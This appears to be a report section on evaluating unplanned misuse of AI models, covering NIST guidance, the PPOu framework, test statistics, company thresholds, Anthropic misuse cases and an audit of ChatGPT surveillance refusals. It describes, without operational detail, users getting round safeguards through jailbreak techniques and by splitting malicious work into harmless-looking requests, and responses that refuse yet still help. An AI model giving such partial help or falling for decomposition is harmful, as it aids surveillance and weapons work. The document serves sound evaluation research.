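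NIST's voluntary draft guidelines start from threats and set developers seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they did this. The first objective is the hardest for an unplanned use. NIST acknowledges that people can apply a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered, which makes misuse difficult to anticipate, measure and monitor. It also warns that cheap early tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. The virology results fit this warning, because models that outscored specialists on written questions gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory.

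### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the assessment of a possible misuse into three stages. Sastry worked at OpenAI at the time. The first stage, plausibility, is about whether the model can do the harmful task at all. The second, performance, is about how well it does the task, and the third, observed use, is about whether people actually use it that way. Assessors must first choose which misuse to assess. Goldstein and Sastry suggest consulting experts, past incidents and existing lists of risks, but accept that an assessment can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

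A tester could establish that photo geolocation is plausible by giving the model a few unpublished photographs and getting one precise answer that isn't a lucky guess. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might succeed with a better prompt, a search tool or some fine-tuning. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, where the assessor treats the misuse as plausible if the model comes close enough that such improvements could make it succeed. GPT-4V could name the city, which by that standard was a warning that more precise geolocation might be possible.

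The assessment also depends on who tests the model. A company's own staff know best how to get results from it, but they may play down risks if they think the company wants to release it. Outside experts know more about particular threats but often have to sign confidentiality agreements, which may deter them from speaking publicly about what they find. A government institute could oversee the testing instead, though it would need access to the model and strong security.

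The performance stage covers quality, reliability, cost, ease of use and improvement over other methods. Anthropic's test on 6,000 photographs measured quality well, but not improvement over other methods. A better experiment would use photographs from volunteers who agree to let others locate them. All the searchers would have ordinary maps and search engines, and half would also have a model. If the searchers with the model found the right street for 40 of 100 photographs and those without it for 15, the uplift would be 25 percentage points.

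Even this trial would leave out real stalkers. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the most informative experiments would need malicious people to cooperate, which would be unethical. The third stage therefore relies on evidence of real-world use, and they recommend recording the exact application, the kind of user and how often the use occurs. Expectations can be wrong about all of these. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

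Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides much of the public evidence on the use of models to find people. It covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A commercial surveillance platform used Anthropic's model, Claude, to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning. An operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to locate Uyghur businesses in Syria. An actor linked to Iran compiled a list of American naval personnel from the captions of public military photographs.

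In two of these cases, the clues to a location were in posts and captions, and Anthropic doesn't describe any of the users as asking Claude to recognise a place from the picture itself. A team that tested only photographs would have measured a real ability but missed this form of misuse. Anthropic had also tested whether Claude could infer location from text, which was closer to what these users did. Its report does not establish how common such misuse is, because the company chose the most notable cases it had found.

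### What 300 harmless results can establish

Suppose testers give a model 300 harmful tasks and it succeeds at none of them. If the true success rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. When no test succeeds, a common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of tests. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tests without a success. A lower limit matters for a popular model, because a rate just under 1% would still allow nearly 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

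The calculation assumes that the testers drew their tasks at random from the same pool as the attempts they want to predict. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten tasks, and the model responds the same way to every rewording, they amount to only ten tests, and the upper limit is about 26%.

An unplanned use is outside the pool altogether. Let w be the share of harmful attempts that involve such uses, and q the model's success rate on them. The overall success rate is

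(1 − w)p + wq

If unplanned uses make up 2% of all uses (w) and the rate among them (q) is 50%, they add one percentage point to the overall rate, about as much as the limit that took 300 tests to establish. Another 30,000 tests from the old pool would narrow the range for p, the rate among planned uses, but would not help estimate q. NIST also notes that performance on one task may be poor evidence of performance on another, even when the two seem related. To learn about q, a developer has to add new kinds of task to the tests or watch what people do after release.

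### Which risks have thresholds

Once testers have measured an ability, the developer must decide what level is acceptable. Several companies have published safety policies with thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards or a delay. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* includes evaluations under one such policy, the Preparedness Framework. At that time, the framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

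Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's also covered cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Neither 2025 policy had a threshold for conventional weapons or surveillance.

OpenAI's criteria help explain the omission. Under the 2025 framework, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stalker finding one house or a drone hitting one car causes far less harm than that. The criteria keep the company focused on catastrophes, which would get little attention if it set thresholds for every harm. But the criteria count each event separately, so they are poorly suited to harms that many people suffer one at a time.

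Companies forbid many of these smaller harms in their usage policies. Anthropic, for example, prohibits weapons development and surveillance without consent. A usage policy mainly gives a company grounds to ban someone after a model is released, whereas a threshold gives it a reason to look for an ability before release. When Anthropic published its scores for geolocation and drone software in September 2026, it did not name a score that would delay a future model, though it could now use those measurements to set one.

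### What Anthropic found after release

In the same month, Anthropic described six cases involving conventional weapons. People used Claude to develop weapons software in four of them and for procurement or intelligence in the other two. In the case closest to computer vision, a small group in Russia, probably freelancers, was building a swarm of attack drones. They trained an image classifier on footage of the war in Ukraine, with "person" among the possible targets, and designed the drones to attack without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, which shows that most of a suspect's activity may reveal little.

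In another case, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design. The platform kept running because it uses other models on local computers.

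Anthropic added its classifiers for weapons development only after finding misuse of this kind. It had acted earlier in biology, where it introduced strong classifiers "out of an abundance of caution", although it acknowledges that its tests gave only ambiguous evidence of danger. In May 2026 these classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. A different researcher, who worked on bird flu, used only Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that this researcher gained little.

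This comparison favours acting early, though it has limits. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the grant application, but the operator of the platform they used was back within days. The platform's developers also sent biology requests to more permissive models from other companies. The classifiers reduced the help that people got from Anthropic's best models, but nobody knows how much they slowed the research. Anthropic is also judging its own safeguards, and it can report only the misuse it detects.

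### Refusals that still give help

Developers often summarise their safeguards as a refusal rate, as OpenAI did when it reported 98%. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) examined what such a rate leaves out by putting 110 surveillance requests to the free web version of ChatGPT. They tested the final set in May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language and 40 of the 55 that used known techniques for getting around safeguards.

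ChatGPT helped with 12 of the 15 requests about physical systems such as camera networks, but only 8 of the 18 about disinformation and censorship. A request to design a large camera network can look like ordinary engineering, and an airport might make the same request. ChatGPT helped most often, in 11 of 12 cases, when a request combined several kinds of surveillance. Hussain and Vincent conclude that it failed to detect the greater risk created by combining individually harmless parts.

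Some responses refused a request but still helped with it. In one, ChatGPT declined to explain how to suppress dissidents and then described how surveillance systems could identify the organisers of a protest. Four others refused but included code for a narrower, still harmful version of the request. Two commonly used automated graders gave all four low scores for harm. A developer relying on such graders would have counted these responses as successes for its safeguards.

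Anthropic reports a similar problem in a real case. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into requests that each looked harmless. The user still obtained software for spying on people's computers. The 90% refusal rate, though accurate, would have given little idea of this outcome.

The refusal rate also depends on which requests the tester counts. OpenAI's 2023 figure covered requests to name the person in a picture. In the audit by Hussain and Vincent, ChatGPT wrote working face-recognition code when asked directly. Someone with named photographs could use such a program to identify people in pictures, which the model itself would refuse to do.

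The audit also has weaknesses. Only one person coded the responses, and the web version of ChatGPT did not show which model was answering. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to show a range of possible answers, so the 60% rate for plain requests doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. They also did not compare the answers with what a web search would have found, and some answers may contain little more than security companies already publish in their brochures.

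That comparison would be more informative than the refusal rate. For each response, an assessor could record whether the advice works, how much time it saves compared with a search, and how serious the likely use is. They would also need to record how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless to journalists and engineers.

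### Safeguards before and after release

Four kinds of safeguard can help with uses that a developer did not foresee. Monitoring means looking for misuse in what people ask a model to do. With staged access, the developer gives the model to a small group first and admits more people over time. Safety classifiers block prohibited requests or answers, and retesting repeats old tests and adds new ones as models and tools improve. Each of them does less for an open-weight model:

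| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can search requests for new kinds of misuse | Hosting companies can watch their own users; elsewhere, investigators have to look for traces |
| Staged access | The developer can widen access gradually and withdraw it | Works only until the developer publishes the weights |
| Safety classifiers | The developer can block requests and update the classifier | People who run the model themselves can leave the classifier out |
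| Retesting | The developer can act on what it finds | Anyone can test the model and publish a warning, but nobody can recall the copies |

Monitoring is the only one of the four approaches that can reveal a misuse nobody has thought of, because it starts from what people do. But it exposes private conversations to the developer, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no data. For open-weight models, Goldstein and Sastry suggest drawing on public sources, interviews, criminal forums and leaked records. NIST says the platforms that distribute models and apps can set terms of use and report evidence of misuse.

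Staged access is good at finding ordinary mistakes. OpenAI began with nearly 200 blind and partially sighted testers in March 2023 and had 16,000 by September. One tester found that the model confidently reported a dish that wasn't on the menu. People who join a trial like this are unlikely to reveal how a stalker or an army would use the model, so a trial that turns up no misuse is weak evidence that the model won't be misused.

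Classifiers work best when harmful requests differ clearly from harmless ones. Anthropic found that its biological classifier let through most of two researchers' work on venoms and toxins, which could lead to either painkillers or weapons. The company had designed the classifier to stop beginners from making known weapons of mass destruction, not to judge an expert's intentions. It concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting may suit virology, where laboratories and universities can vouch for people, but vetting everyone who wants to know where a photograph was taken would be much harder.

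Retesting takes little work once the test exists. If OpenAI gave each new model the photographs it used for GPT-4V, it would see when the answers improved from the right city to the right street. A new search tool or a better prompting technique is also a reason to retest, because either can improve a model's results without any change to the model. Open-weight models have an advantage here because outsiders can fine-tune and examine them without the developer's permission.

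### Monitoring or precaution

The 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), concluded that the evidence at that time did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting and evaluating evidence, and be ready to act. Open weights let small companies and researchers build on a model, and let users keep their data on their own computers. An early restriction would give up these benefits to prevent harms that might never occur.

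The argument for precaution is that a release is hard to reverse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has an unplanned harmful use that would cause 10 units of harm a month, and that monitoring would discover it after four months. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and can then block the use completely, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 4, or 2 units. If the model is open-weight and the harmful use continues for three years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 36, or 18 units.

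Suppose the developer could delay the release by three months for more testing, losing 12 units of benefit. If the tests were certain to find the harmful use and the developer could then prevent it, the delay would be worthwhile only for the open-weight model. If the tests had only a 50% chance of finding it, the delay would prevent an average of 9 units of harm from the open-weight model and would not be worthwhile for either model. Precaution is therefore least effective against the uses that are hardest to imagine. It also achieves less if people can already download a similar model.

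Developers can monitor how a model is used only when it runs on servers they can observe. Anthropic found the drone project because the group used its servers, and it would have seen nothing if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. For open-weight models, governments can more easily monitor what the models are able to do than what people do with them. They would need to test each major release, with tools and fine-tuning, and compare it with the models already available. Testing can't undo a release, but police, armed forces and privacy regulators can use the results to see what they should prepare for, and the tests can give the next developer a reason to test before publishing.
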